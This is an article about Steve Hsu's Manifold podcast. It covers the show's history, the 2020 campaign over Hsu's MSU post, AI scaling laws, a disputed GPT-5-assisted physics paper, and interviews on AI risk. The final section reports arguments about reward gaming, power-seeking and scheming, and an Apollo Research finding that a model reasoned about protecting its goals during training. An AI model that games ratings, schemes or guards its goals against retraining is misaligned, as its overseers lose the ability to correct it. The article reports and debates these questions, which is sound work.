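# The Manifold podcast and its coverage of AI and technology

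## How the podcast began, how it is made and who listens

Manifold is an interview podcast about science, technology and politics. The physicist Steve Hsu started it in January 2019 with Corey Washington, a friend and colleague at Michigan State University, and now hosts it alone. On the podcast's page, Hsu defines "manifold" both as an adjective meaning "many and various" and as a term from geometry for a space that looks ordinary close to any one point.

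The show has had two runs. The first, in 2019 and 2020, had both hosts and went up to episode 50. When Hsu restarted the show, he numbered the episodes from 1 again, so each low number refers to two episodes. For example, one episode 16, from 2019, features John Schulman of the AI company OpenAI, and the other, from the second run, features Tim Palmer on climate models.

Hsu studied at Caltech and Berkeley, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard, and taught at Yale and the University of Oregon. Michigan State made him its vice president for research in 2012, and he is still a professor there. He has also founded SafeWeb, which let people browse the web anonymously; Genomic Prediction, which tests the DNA of IVF embryos; Othram, a forensic genetics company; and SuperFocus.ai, an artificial intelligence company. His blog, Information Processing, is more than a decade older than the podcast.

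Washington was director of analytics in Hsu's research office, and the two had known each other for almost thirty years. In the blurb for *Manifold*'s first run, they advertised doctorates in neuroscience, philosophy and theoretical physics between them. The physics doctorate is Hsu's, so the other two are presumably Washington's.

### The first run

Michigan State's Office of Research and Innovation launched the podcast, with a new episode every two weeks, according to Podcast Business Journal's *A Much Deeper Look At The Issues* (2019). Hsu said he wanted something "somewhat more accessible than a specialized academic seminar" that still went deep into new research. Washington argued that a podcast could reach more people than a campus lecture, which happens once in one room, because they can play it whenever they like. The announcement said that the philosopher Sam Kerstein would discuss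 the ethics of gene editing on a future episode, and that Joseph Cesario, a psychologist at Michigan State, would discuss racial bias in police shootings on another.

The early episodes covered a wide range of subjects. According to Play Podcasts' *Manifold* page, the hosts began on 24 January 2019 with a 22-minute episode on the gene-edited babies recently born in China. In April they discussed whether violence against technological society could ever be justified with David Skrbina, a philosopher who had exchanged letters with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, for almost a decade. Two weeks later the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued against building the next big particle collider.

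Episode 50, the last of the run, gives a fair idea of how the two hosts, Washington and Hsu, worked together. The guest was Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Washington had read up on the subject and steered the conversation toward method, including the Brier score, which measures a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Hsu interrupted to ask Hatch to explain to listeners how a forecasting tournament works, then kept asking whether the government used any of these methods. He said the economist Robin Hanson had told him that better forecasting methods work but that leaders lack the incentive to adopt them. Hatch was more optimistic, but admitted he did not know how much the agencies had adopted.

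### The campaign of June 2020

Cesario came on the show on 30 May and 27 June 2019. According to the show notes, he argued in the first conversation that "there is no widespread racial bias in police shootings", drawing on national crime data and on experiments with officers in a realistic simulator. He also said that bias probably does exist in other uses of force, such as tasers. The second conversation was about the methods of social psychology and the field's leftward political lean.

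A year later, during the protests over police violence, this work became part of a campaign against Hsu. The order of events comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Hsu (2020) excerpted on his blog, with his own comments in brackets. On 3 June 2020 an op-ed in the Journal cited Cesario. On 9 June the university's email newsletter noted the citation. On 10 June the Graduate Employees Union published a long Twitter thread denouncing Hsu, and by the next day the newsletter's editors had apologized for running the item.

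The union's president gave a different account of how it started in *With Friends Like These* (Bird, 2020). Bird wrote that 10 June was a day set aside for discussing racism in science, that a group of faculty and graduate students was looking for something concrete to do, and that Hsu's name came up because people had complained about his views before. The two accounts are compatible, because the newsletter may have brought Hsu to mind, though Bird does not mention it.

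The charges went well beyond Cesario. The State News reported in *Hundreds of MSU professors, GEU call to remove VP of research* (2020) that the union accused Hsu of scientific racism, sexism and eugenics, and linked to blog posts going back to 2008. It said he believed in innate differences in IQ between groups and had failed to disclose his stake in Genomic Prediction in research papers, one of which did need a correction on that point. The union accepted that a scholar may express such views, but its main argument for removing him as vice president was that the person who steers research money and graduate study is in a different position, because those views could shape who gets support. Bird said the union did not want to affect Hsu's professorship or tenure.

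On 12 June, in *Twitter Attacks, and a Defense of Scientific Inquiry*, Hsu (2020) called the accusations "entirely false" and said his critics had taken video clips out of context and misrepresented his posts. In his later resignation post, Hsu (2020) added that nobody had accused him of bias in eight years and well over a thousand cases of hiring and promotion, and that annual research spending had risen from about $500 million to about $700 million. On the scientific question, he said he was defending other people's right to study genetic differences, and that his own opposition to racism did not depend on the results of such studies.

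That is a reply to the charge of racism, but it is weaker against the argument about the office. Hsu seems to have partly conceded that argument in private. The State News, in *Dueling petitions* (2020), quoted a letter supporting Hsu in which Washington mentions that Hsu agreed with the union that a vice president's speech is not quite as free as a professor's. Washington himself agreed "only to a certain extent".

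By the night of 17 June, a general petition for removal had about 700 signatures and one from professors and graduate students had about 470, while a petition supporting Hsu had about 970. About two thirds of the signatures on the open letter against him included a current Michigan State affiliation, while about 9% of those on the letter supporting him included any tie to the university. Hsu later put his total at more than 1,700 signatures, including those of Steven Pinker, Scott Aaronson and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither side could verify its signatures. According to Hsu, someone had signed the name of his co-host, Washington, to the petition against Hsu.

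### Did the podcast itself figure in it?

The podcast figured in the union's criticism of Hsu through two of its guests. Hsu wrote that the union had called him a racist "because I interviewed MSU Psychology professor Joe Cesario". The union's thread covered more than that, but the interview was certainly part of it. The blog archive shows that Hsu re-posted the first Cesario interview at the start of June 2020. The State News also quoted a blog entry from that period as saying there is no widespread racial bias in police shootings, in almost the same words as the episode's show notes. The entry that offended people was therefore very likely the re-posted episode. Washington took responsibility for originally inviting Cesario. He said that he had read a book arguing the opposite case beforehand, and that he knew of other studies that did find disparities in police stops and in lesser uses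 of force.

The other guest was Ron Unz, publisher of the Unz Review, who appeared on 16 May 2019 to talk about the mortgage crisis, his website and Harvard admissions. Critics pointed out that Unz promotes Holocaust denial. Washington replied that he had not known this and that the subject never came up on the show. This did not satisfy John Jackson, a Michigan State professor who studies the history of scientific racism. He complained that appearing on a university podcast makes someone like Unz look respectable, and that Hsu had either known about Unz's views or not bothered to check, though he did not accuse Hsu of sharing them. The complaint about Hsu's knowledge seems hard to answer, since the website was one of the advertised topics.

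(The video clips that the university president apologized for came from another show altogether. They were from an interview Hsu gave in 2017 to Stefan Molyneux, whom the union described as a white supremacist.)

On 18 June the student government voted for Hsu's removal, as The State News reported in *ASMSU calls to remove Stephen Hsu as Research VP* (2020). The next day the president, Samuel Stanley, announced that Hsu would step down as vice president on 1 July and return to the faculty. In MSUToday's *Statement on resignation of Stephen Hsu* (2020), Stanley said he supported academic freedom for the faculty, but that people take senior administrators to be "speaking for the university as a whole". The union had made a similar argument about the office. Stanley did not say whether he thought the other charges were true. Hsu wrote that he had agreed to resign because he served at the president's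 pleasure, and complained that nobody had investigated the facts.

### What happened to Cesario's study

Headlines such as The College Fix's *Scholar forced to resign over study that found police shootings not biased* tied the resignation to one study. Most of the argument was about a 2019 paper in the journal PNAS that had already been corrected. Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020) covered the correction in early May, which critics called an "opaque half measure". On 6 July, Cesario and Johnson (2020) explained in *Statement on the retraction of "Officer characteristics and racial disparities"* why they had asked the journal to withdraw the paper.

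Their mistake was one of inference. They had collected data on people whom police shot dead in 2015 and asked whether the race of the officer went with the race of the person killed. Once they allowed for local demographics and crime rates, it did not. Data like these tell you about P(race | shot), the racial make-up of those who were shot. Most readers wanted to know P(shot | race), the chance that a person of a given race gets shot. The two are linked by Bayes' rule:

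P(shot | race) = P(race | shot) × P(shot) / P(race)

The problem is the last term, which stands for the racial make-up of the pool of people at risk. Black Americans are shot more often than their share of the whole population would predict, but mostly not more often than their share of people involved in violent crime would predict, as far as anyone can estimate that share. Cesario and Johnson said that their paper could not settle the matter and that they had carelessly written as if it could.

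Conservative outlets read the retraction as surrender, partly because the authors had named articles by the commentator Heather Mac Donald as misuses of the paper in their first statement. The authors then removed her name and added that political pressure had played no part, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020). They also asked MSUToday's editors to take down the university's news story on the study, *The truth behind racial disparities in fatal police shootings* (2019). Cesario told Retraction Watch that Hsu's office had paid for a shooting simulator but had not funded the retracted research.

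The retraction of the PNAS study does not directly undo what Cesario said on the podcast. The episode came out almost two months before the university's story on that study, and the show notes link to a different paper of his, on shootings in 2015 and 2016, which he and Johnson continued to cite in their statement. The retraction does show how much the result depends on the pool chosen for comparison. "No widespread racial bias" follows if crime rates are the right comparison and the crime figures are themselves unbiased. A 2020 study by the statistician Lucas Mentch, which The State News cited, found that the deaths looked about as expected when compared with arrests. Mentch pointed out that any bias in who gets arrested would then carry over to who gets shot.

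### The break and the restart

The podcast's first run ended with episode 50, which appeared on Hsu's blog in the first half of June 2020. His resignation is a plausible reason, though none of the coverage confirms it. He no longer ran the research office that had launched the show, and listeners had been sending their corrections to a university address.

The second run opened with James Lee, a researcher in psychology and behavior genetics. It probably began around the start of 2022, after a gap of some twenty months, counting back from the dated episodes of 2024 at one episode a fortnight. Hsu opened by calling the show a continuation of the old one after a hiatus, and said "it's mostly going to be me and less Corey". Why Corey Washington left is not on record. Hsu gave no reason, and neither does anything written at the time of the campaign. Washington had defended Hsu in public in 2020,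 so there is no sign that they quarreled over the campaign.

### How the show is made now

In May 2026, the directory Play Podcasts listed 162 episodes of Hsu's *Manifold* across its two runs, totaling roughly 200 hours of audio. The median episode lasts an hour and 13 minutes. The schedule is fortnightly, and Hsu averaged one numbered episode every 14 days from August 2024 to May 2026.

The ten episodes from January to early May 2026 are a reasonable sample of the show. Seven were interviews, including one that Hsu recorded in Shenzhen with an investor in Chinese technology and others that came from filming for a documentary about AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two were joint episodes with the podcast Seeking Truth From Facts, in which Hsu and its host, Alf, discuss world politics. The pair had made at least two more in 2025. The remaining episode had no guest listed. Episodes ran from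 47 minutes to two hours and 14 minutes. Five of the ten had AI as a main subject, compared with two of the first seventeen in 2019.

In some episodes Hsu speaks without a guest. Early in the second run, he answered questions that readers of his blog had emailed him, most of them about genomics. He records other solo episodes while travelling. In Reykjavik in 2024 he talked about genetics, chess and the scaling-up of AI, and he recorded *AI Summer 2026* in a Taipei hotel after a few months of travel that also included California, Bangkok, Singapore, Hong Kong and Beijing. He records at conferences too. He interviewed Robin Hanson at one in 2024 and ended with questions from the audience.

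Hsu's blog post for an episode typically includes the video, a list of chapters and a link to the audio and transcript, as in *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young*. The transcripts are very useful for checking claims, but they can contain errors. In the podcast's first run, Hsu and Washington warned readers that the transcripts were machine-generated and sometimes mixed up the speakers. In the transcript for episode 50, Hatch explains that a trader in a prediction market gets a dollar "if you're corrupt" (he must have said "correct"). Washington also squares 0.3 and gets 0.9, though readers would need the audio to know whether that error was his or the machine's.

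### Who listens

Nobody has published a total audience figure. On the app Castbox, Hsu's *Manifold* had 366 subscribers and 9,183 plays when it had 150 episodes, or about 61 plays an episode. According to MyPodcastData, the podcast ranked 53rd in Britain, 70th in the United States and 93rd in Germany in Apple's natural sciences chart on 15 June 2026.

These figures don't show how many people listen or who they are. The Castbox count covers only that app, so it leaves out Apple, Spotify and YouTube, where Hsu posts video versions. A chart position gives only the podcast's rank within a category, so 70th could mean hundreds of listeners or many thousands.

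There are only hints about who listens. The show has a Discord group, which grew out of meetups with Hsu in San Francisco, New York, Singapore, Beijing and Shanghai. That suggests a following with ties to both the American technology world and East Asia, though meetups attract the keenest listeners, and Hsu holds them where he happens to travel.

The other hint is a job advertisement. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Manifold* reproduces the notice, which Hsu put in the show notes "for some friends at Mechanize". Mechanize, a startup whose customers include the top AI labs, builds environments for training and testing large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and reason in words. The advertised technical roles pay $300,000 to $500,000. One $500,000 role is for an engineer to build tests that catch misaligned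 behavior in models, and a $300,000 role is for someone to invent puzzles that LLMs cannot yet solve. Hsu tells his "highly selected" readership that anyone who applies through his link has a "VERY GOOD CHANCE" of an interview.

The notice now appears even under 2019 episodes about ants or prion disease, so somebody must have added it to the whole back catalogue at once. It is good evidence of who Hsu thinks his listeners are, and Mechanize apparently thought his followers worth a special link. It is unknown how many of them applied or got jobs. Hsu does not say whether Mechanize paid for the notice. Whether or not it did, he is on friendly terms with a company that supplies the AI labs his show often discusses, and he has an AI company of his own.

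## What the podcast says AI can do, from GPT-2 to research physics

### GPT-2 and the bet on size

Hsu (2019) posted the show's interview with John Schulman of OpenAI that August, six months after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 was tiny by later standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learned by predicting the next word of text scraped from the web. Hsu thought its stories read like the work of a bad Tolkien fan, but he was impressed that it had learned that elves fight orcs and that orcs carry axes without anyone entering those facts by hand. Older AI projects had people type in such facts one by one, and failed.

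Schulman co-led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. He said it would be hard to find a set of tasks that were definitely out of reach for GPT-2's method. If you keep making the language model better, he said, "it's not clear what it won't be able to do". Hsu added that researchers used to fear a network would get stuck at a mediocre setting during training, but that this almost never happens in very large networks. He said a network with a trillion connections and more text should therefore be better, and he knew of no theoretical reason why it wouldn't be. Washington, who had been around MIT's linguists in the 1980s, admitted he would have said "no way in hell" before seeing the results.

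The bet on larger models succeeded, and by 2026 Hsu was mentioning models with trillions of parameters in passing. Schulman's one big reservation, that models learn much more slowly from experience than people do, also still applies. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota had beaten the world champions, but then players on the internet found tricks that beat it. A person who loses to a trick learns from it at once, while the bot needed thousands of hours of play to adjust. Models still need a great many examples. Hsu said in 2026 that progress in mathematics and physics came largely from solutions that the labs pay professors and postdocs to write out, a process he called "brute force-ish".

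### What ten times the compute buys

In 2024 Hsu returned to the subject in *AI Global Odyssey*, a solo episode about Silicon Valley, Singapore and call centers in the Philippines. The episode notes link to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which gives a formula for how language models improve with size. Hsu discussed AI scaling again later that year in Reykjavik.

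The formula is about loss, which measures how surprised a model is, on average, by the word that actually comes next. Kaplan's team found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, provided you spend the computing well:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate the loss from a huge training run before paying for it. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

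A team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann revised the result in 2022. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended a network with about 5.5 times the parameters, trained on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on over four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two took about the same compute to train, and Chinchilla performed better. The DeepMind formula also has a floor, because no model can perfectly predict what people write, so the 11% cuts can't go on forever.

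Since then, much of the progress has come from training models to reason after they have learned to predict text, and from letting them use far more computing on each answer. Hsu believes this later training explains most of the recent gains in mathematics and physics, though he says he doesn't know for certain. So although the 2020 law helps explain why the labs kept building bigger models, it is a poor guide to the abilities of models in 2026.

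### Two forecasts from 2023

In May 2023 Hsu gave a lecture on LLMs to physicists at Oxford and released it as episode 35. He was confident that existing data and computing power would "easily produce superhuman capability in almost any domain", at least where the task was fairly narrow. The trouble was hallucination, meaning that models make up plausible falsehoods. He read a chart of OpenAI's as showing that GPT-4 did this 20 to 30% of the time. (The chart covers questions that OpenAI had chosen to catch models out, so ordinary use was presumably better.)

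Hsu's company, SuperFocus, was selling a system designed to make AI answers more reliable. A small model breaks up the user's question and fetches the relevant passages from a trusted source, such as a textbook. A big model like GPT-4 writes an answer using only those passages. Another small model then compares the answer with the source and can send it back for revision. Hsu compared the big model to a brilliant magazine writer who is sometimes high, and the small ones to the editor and the fact-checker. He said the system answered more than 99% of textbook questions correctly in the company's tests. He was describing his own product, though, and answering from a textbook is much easier than answering from all of human knowledge.

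Hsu expected the next five years or so to bring generalist models that sometimes hallucinate, alongside narrow ones that don't. He was right about the generalist models, but his prediction about narrow ones looks weaker, since by 2025 he relied on general models for his own specialized research.

Soon after the lecture, Hsu interviewed three SuperFocus engineers, whom he introduced as Ryan, Jordan and Rahul. Hsu forecast that within about five years people would combine an LLM, a reliable memory and a simple planner, and that the public would take the result for AGI even though engineers knew there had been no great leap. His forecast described the development of AI products well. Agents built from models, tools and memory now do a lot of real work, and Hsu estimated that AI writes 90% or more of the code at the labs. Rahul thought that within six months or a year the best general model might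 be an open one, free to download. That didn't happen, but open models stayed close behind. In summer 2026 Hsu rated a Chinese open model slightly below the best American models.

The worst call was about the chipmaker Nvidia. Engineers had learned to store a model's parameters with far fewer digits, so decent models could run on a laptop or even a phone. Hsu suspected that investors hadn't noticed this and that it might reduce demand for expensive chips. He said it was perhaps "not a bad time to take some profits", but added that he had no strong conviction. Nvidia was then worth about a trillion dollars. It passed five trillion in October 2025, as cheaper answers evidently increased demand for AI.

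### One model proposes, another checks

The fact-checker in the SuperFocus design came back in a more ambitious form in October 2025, when Hsu interviewed Lin Yang, a computer scientist at UCLA. Yang and his co-author, Yichen Huang, had built a system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. It works like this:

1. One copy of a model writes a complete solution.
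2. A second copy, with instructions to act as an examiner, goes through the solution line by line and lists errors and gaps.
3. The first copy revises the solution using the list.
4. The two repeat this until the solution passes several examinations in a row, or the system gives up.

Huang and Yang reported that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with each of three commercial models. The same models scored only about 21 to 38% when Huang and Yang picked the best of 32 single attempts, so most of the gain came from the checking.

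An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's proposals are right 20% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The checker passes 180 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the proposals that pass are right. If a second checker is just as good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it passes 162 of those right proposals and 8 of the wrong ones, which raises the share that are right to 95%.

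But this depends on the checkers' errors being unrelated. If the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, it passes the same 80 wrong proposals and the figure stays at 69%, even with a hundred more such checkers. Repeated checks by one model can catch its random slips, but not the errors it makes consistently.

Hsu used the same method by hand for physics, with GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. He gave the checker only a few lines of instructions, telling it that it was a world-class theoretical physicist and should review every equation and step. He treats disagreement among the models as a strong sign that an idea is bad, and agreement as a weaker sign that it is good. This is sensible, though models from different companies were trained on largely the same papers, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

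### The physics paper

In late 2025, Hsu announced in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* what he believed was the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI. The journal Physics Letters B had accepted the article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), after peer review. His post about it on X got around half a million views.

The subject is linearity, a basic feature of quantum mechanics. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time, is linear, which means that adding two solutions gives another solution. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg asked whether this is exactly true, and tried adding small terms that depend on the state itself. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that such terms would allow signals to travel faster than light. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran have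 since proposed a version meant to avoid the problem. Hsu wanted a general test for which nonlinear terms are compatible with relativity.

The test relies on an old formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Think of spacetime as a loaf that you can cut into slices, each slice being the whole of space at one moment. Relativity has no preferred way of cutting it, so predictions mustn't depend on the cut. Suppose you push a slice slightly forward in time at point x and then at point y, where x and y are too far apart for light to get from one to the other. Doing it in the opposite order has to give the same result. In ordinary quantum theory this comes down to a condition on the energy density H:

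H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0

If H also depends on the state, a push at y changes the energy density at x by changing the state. The condition therefore gets extra terms, which must also vanish. GPT-5 contributed this longer condition.

The idea came up by accident while Hsu was testing models on his own old papers. He asked GPT-5 to compare the early work on nonlinear quantum mechanics with a field-theory treatment like the one in his 2014 paper. GPT-5 summarized that paper well and ended by offering to sketch a Tomonaga–Schwinger version. Hsu accepted and got the key equation within seconds. He claims no credit for the idea. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, notes that Hsu's question had already pointed the model in roughly the right direction, but still found the idea neat and would have been impressed to get it from a graduate student.

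The models were useful again when a referee asked Hsu to apply the test to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. This required working out how two regions of the past overlap. GPT-5 got it right, according to Hsu's own check. Gemini and Qwen-Max got it wrong at first but reached the correct answer after several rounds of checking.

The models also wasted a lot of his time. One suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which isn't his area. He had to learn enough of it to see that the idea was hopeless, because the theorems rest on axioms that a nonlinear theory probably breaks. His rule about disagreement came from this episode, in which the checking models had never agreed about the suggestion.

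(Hsu describes himself as completely transparent about all this, and he was, once the journal had accepted the paper. The paper's own acknowledgements mention AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". A referee reading that would not have guessed where the main idea came from.)

### What the critics found

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded in December 2025 with *We are in the era of Science Slop* on his blog, superposer. He first complained that the paper was correct but pointless, because Gisin and Polchinski had settled the matter 35 years earlier. After looking more closely, he decided that GPT-5's test doesn't test for nonlinearity.

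Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the argument in full. What matters to the test is whether the energy at a point depends only on what is at that point (local) or also on what is elsewhere (nonlocal):

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes (Weinberg's type) |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails (Kaplan and Rajendran's type) |

Whether the theory is linear makes no difference. The theory in the top right corner is the one that Gisin and Polchinski had shown to conflict with relativity.

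It conflicts because of entanglement, which plays no part in GPT-5's test. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of particles whose spins are opposite but otherwise undecided. Bob's particle has an added energy term proportional to its average spin. That average is initially zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the spin of Bob's particle must point down. Its average spin is then −1, and the extra term switches on at once, however far away he is.

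Hsu's paper answers this by arguing that nonlinear evolution would eventually break the condition even in Weinberg's type of theory, because quantities at distant points would stop being independent of each other. Oppenheim calls this claim unwarranted, and Kajuri thinks it is unproven and probably false. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, redid the calculation and found that the condition holds, contrary to the central claim of Hsu's paper. (Diósi says that the nonlinear theory respects relativity's freedom of slicing but still loses causality, whereas Oppenheim counts the faster-than-light effect as a breach of relativity.) By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) was describing the argument that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as one that others had rebutted.

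Hsu left his best reply under Oppenheim's essay. He argued that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their theory escapes the old objections, yet it fails the new test, so the test may be "more powerful than you think". Kajuri partly agrees that the test can expose theories whose nonlocality is hidden in their dependence on the state, and that this would be worth having. But Kajuri also pointed to a result from the late 1990s, by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down in general for realistic numbers of dimensions. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between distant slices and doesn't affect the small local pushes. He may be right, and Kajuri had left open whether the approach could be rescued.

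Other reactions were less technical. Woit (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, called the paper nonsense and noted that Hsu, as an AI entrepreneur, has a motive to promote AI physics. In the comments, Sabine Hossenfelder, who criticized particle colliders during the podcast's first run, said "nonsense" was too harsh, arguing that most human papers in the foundations of quantum mechanics also mix up their terms.

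In 2026 Hsu still said that the paper was "all correct" and that many people had simply disliked the involvement of AI. Some surely had, but that doesn't answer the objections from Oppenheim and Diósi, which would apply equally if Hsu had thought of everything himself.

The critics seem to be right on the main point. GPT-5 made a real but modest contribution by producing an equation that nobody has yet found in earlier work. The mistake is about what the equation shows. GPT-5 first offered to show why nonlinear evolution "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics", which is the claim that Diósi refutes. Hsu's checkers went over the steps that followed, and he also got a favorable report from Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research assistant. The journal's referee let the claim through too. When Oppenheim gave the published paper to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus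 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for review, none of them found the flaw until he pointed them to it. This is an actual case of a second checker missing the same error as the first. Hsu had concluded that his workflow gives results "both innovative and technically sound", but his main example is evidence against their being technically sound.

AI could still do physics. In March 2026, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) described supervising Claude through a calculation in high-energy theory. This produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Latent Space covered new results in quantum gravity that physicists got from GPT in under three days and then spent three weeks verifying. Hsu was early and picked a bad example, but within months he was right about his general claim that experts could get real research out of these models.

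### Summer 2026 and models that improve themselves

In *State of AI, Summer 2026* (Hsu, 2026), Hsu said that most of the researchers he knew were using AI daily. Some departments had discussed admitting fewer doctoral students, because a professor can get help from a model without spending years training it. He placed the models "maybe not quite" at the level of the very best human researchers, and left open whether they could have truly new ideas or only combine old ones. His example was the Erdős unit distance problem, where a model had succeeded by combining two distant areas of mathematics. He suspects that most human originality is also recombination. His caution about comparing models to the very best researchers was soon outdated, because by December AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

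The boldest forecast in the episode is about recursive self-improvement, in which each model designs a better successor. Hsu thinks the main obstacles are training data and network design, where he guesses that improvements of ten or a hundred times are still possible. He doesn't see writing code as an obstacle, since AI already writes most of it and the core training program may be only a few hundred lines long. Thinking up a better network design is a lot like research in applied mathematics, so he watches how good the models are at that kind of research.

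His example is a change the Chinese company DeepSeek made to its networks. Information normally passes through a network one layer at a time. Researchers at ByteDance had added side channels that carry information past several layers, but these made training unstable. DeepSeek fixed this by putting a mathematical constraint on the matrices that control the channels. (Hsu said the squares of the entries in each row and column must add up to one. In DeepSeek's published method, the entries themselves are non-negative and add up to one.) Each ingredient was already in the literature. Hsu thought a model could soon find such a combination, test it on a small network and use it to train its successor. He thought "really significant" self-improvement was possible within a year or two. In December 2025 he had said AGI was probably further off than people had recently thought, so he had become noticeably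 more bullish in half a year. The forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to judge.

He is less definite about teams of agents. A thousand copies of a model working together for weeks might do things no single copy can, just as a large number of atoms behaves in ways you wouldn't guess from one. Nobody knows, he said, partly because it takes so long to test a big team. He mentioned a talk in which Noam Brown said that existing tests mostly measure what one model can do in a short time, and so may understate what it can do in a group.

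## What guests and host say about the dangers of AI

In 2026 Hsu devoted much of the podcast to the dangers of AI, largely because he was helping to make a documentary about them with John Greer and Lei Huang. The film was first called *Dreamers and Doomers*. According to the episode notes for *AI DOOM*, it is set in the San Francisco Bay Area in the last days before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. By the time Hsu released *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the title was *Machine God*. Hsu does the main interviews, Greer and Huang add questions at the end, and Hsu also releases the recordings as podcast episodes. His episode notes don't give a release date for the film.

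Hsu told one guest that the film would deal almost entirely with existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and would barely mention jobs. He interviewed Jesse Hoogland at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office with room for 120 AI safety researchers, and Richard Ngo at the San Francisco group house where Ngo lives. He met Jaan Tallinn and Guillaume Verdon at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where much of the AI safety community gathers. The "doomers" in the first title are people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Tallinn finds the word horrible and prefers "anti-extinctionists".

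### Why AI might not want what we want

Hoogland trained as a physicist in Amsterdam and runs Timaeus, a research group of ten or twenty people. Hsu asked him how he would persuade an intelligent skeptic, such as a 60-year-old chemistry professor, that AI is dangerous. Hoogland began with how fast AI is improving. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a person. That length has kept doubling at a steady rate. Hoogland expected AI to manage a full day's work within four years. His forecast was too cautious, because by December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

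Fast progress could be disruptive without being fatal, so the rest of the argument is about where a model's goals come from. Training rewards certain behavior rather than specifying goals, and many different sets of goals would produce that behavior. A model with the goal of helping people and one with the goal of getting high ratings might give identical answers throughout training, then act very differently once the second finds a way to get high ratings without helping anyone. Hoogland adds that some habits, such as gathering power, are useful for almost any goal, so they could appear whichever goals the model ends up with. A system much more capable than people could get rid of them because they were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

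He does see a reason for hope. Models learn first from what people wrote on the internet, so they pick up a good deal about what people want. But the labs then put more and more computing power into reinforcement learning, and he worries that this is erasing what the models learned from people.

He also thinks his field focuses too narrowly on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its makers' goals until it is strong enough to stop pretending. In the alternative he describes, a system without any deceit truly wants the best for people but might, like a parent, keep removing the options it considers bad for them, until they no longer control very much.

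Verdon thinks these fears project human nature onto machines. He told Hsu that people evolved to watch for threats, whereas a model starts up, reads some notes like the hero of *Memento*, does some work and shuts down. He says models have little to no interest in their own survival. If that changes, he thinks the real danger will be people who threaten to unplug them and bomb their data centers.

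That is a fair account of how a chatbot runs, but it doesn't answer Hoogland's argument, which doesn't require a survival instinct, only a goal that is easier to reach if the system keeps running. The factual claim also looks weaker since October 2026, when the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Even so, a model can evidently think about which goals will survive without having a lasting memory.

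### What singular learning theory could add

Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which connects a network's behavior to the geometry of its training. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to reduce its loss. You can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with training as a walk downhill.

Take a toy network with a single weight, w. If the loss is w², the lowest point is at w = 0. If the loss is w⁴, the lowest point is in the same place, and a network sitting there is equally good in both cases. But now nudge the weight. To keep the loss under 0.0001, the first network has to stay within 0.01 of the bottom, while the second can wander ten times as far. The theory captures this in a number, λ (lambda). The volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum behaves like this:

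volume ∝ ε^λ

λ is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. A lower λ means a flatter valley. For an idealized learner that has seen n examples, the extra error on new data is about λ/n, so a flatter valley means less error.

Hoogland hopes that nudging models and watching how they respond will help tell apart those that behave alike for different reasons. He compares the method to hitting the system on the head with a hammer. If two models pass the same tests but respond differently to nudges, they probably work differently inside.

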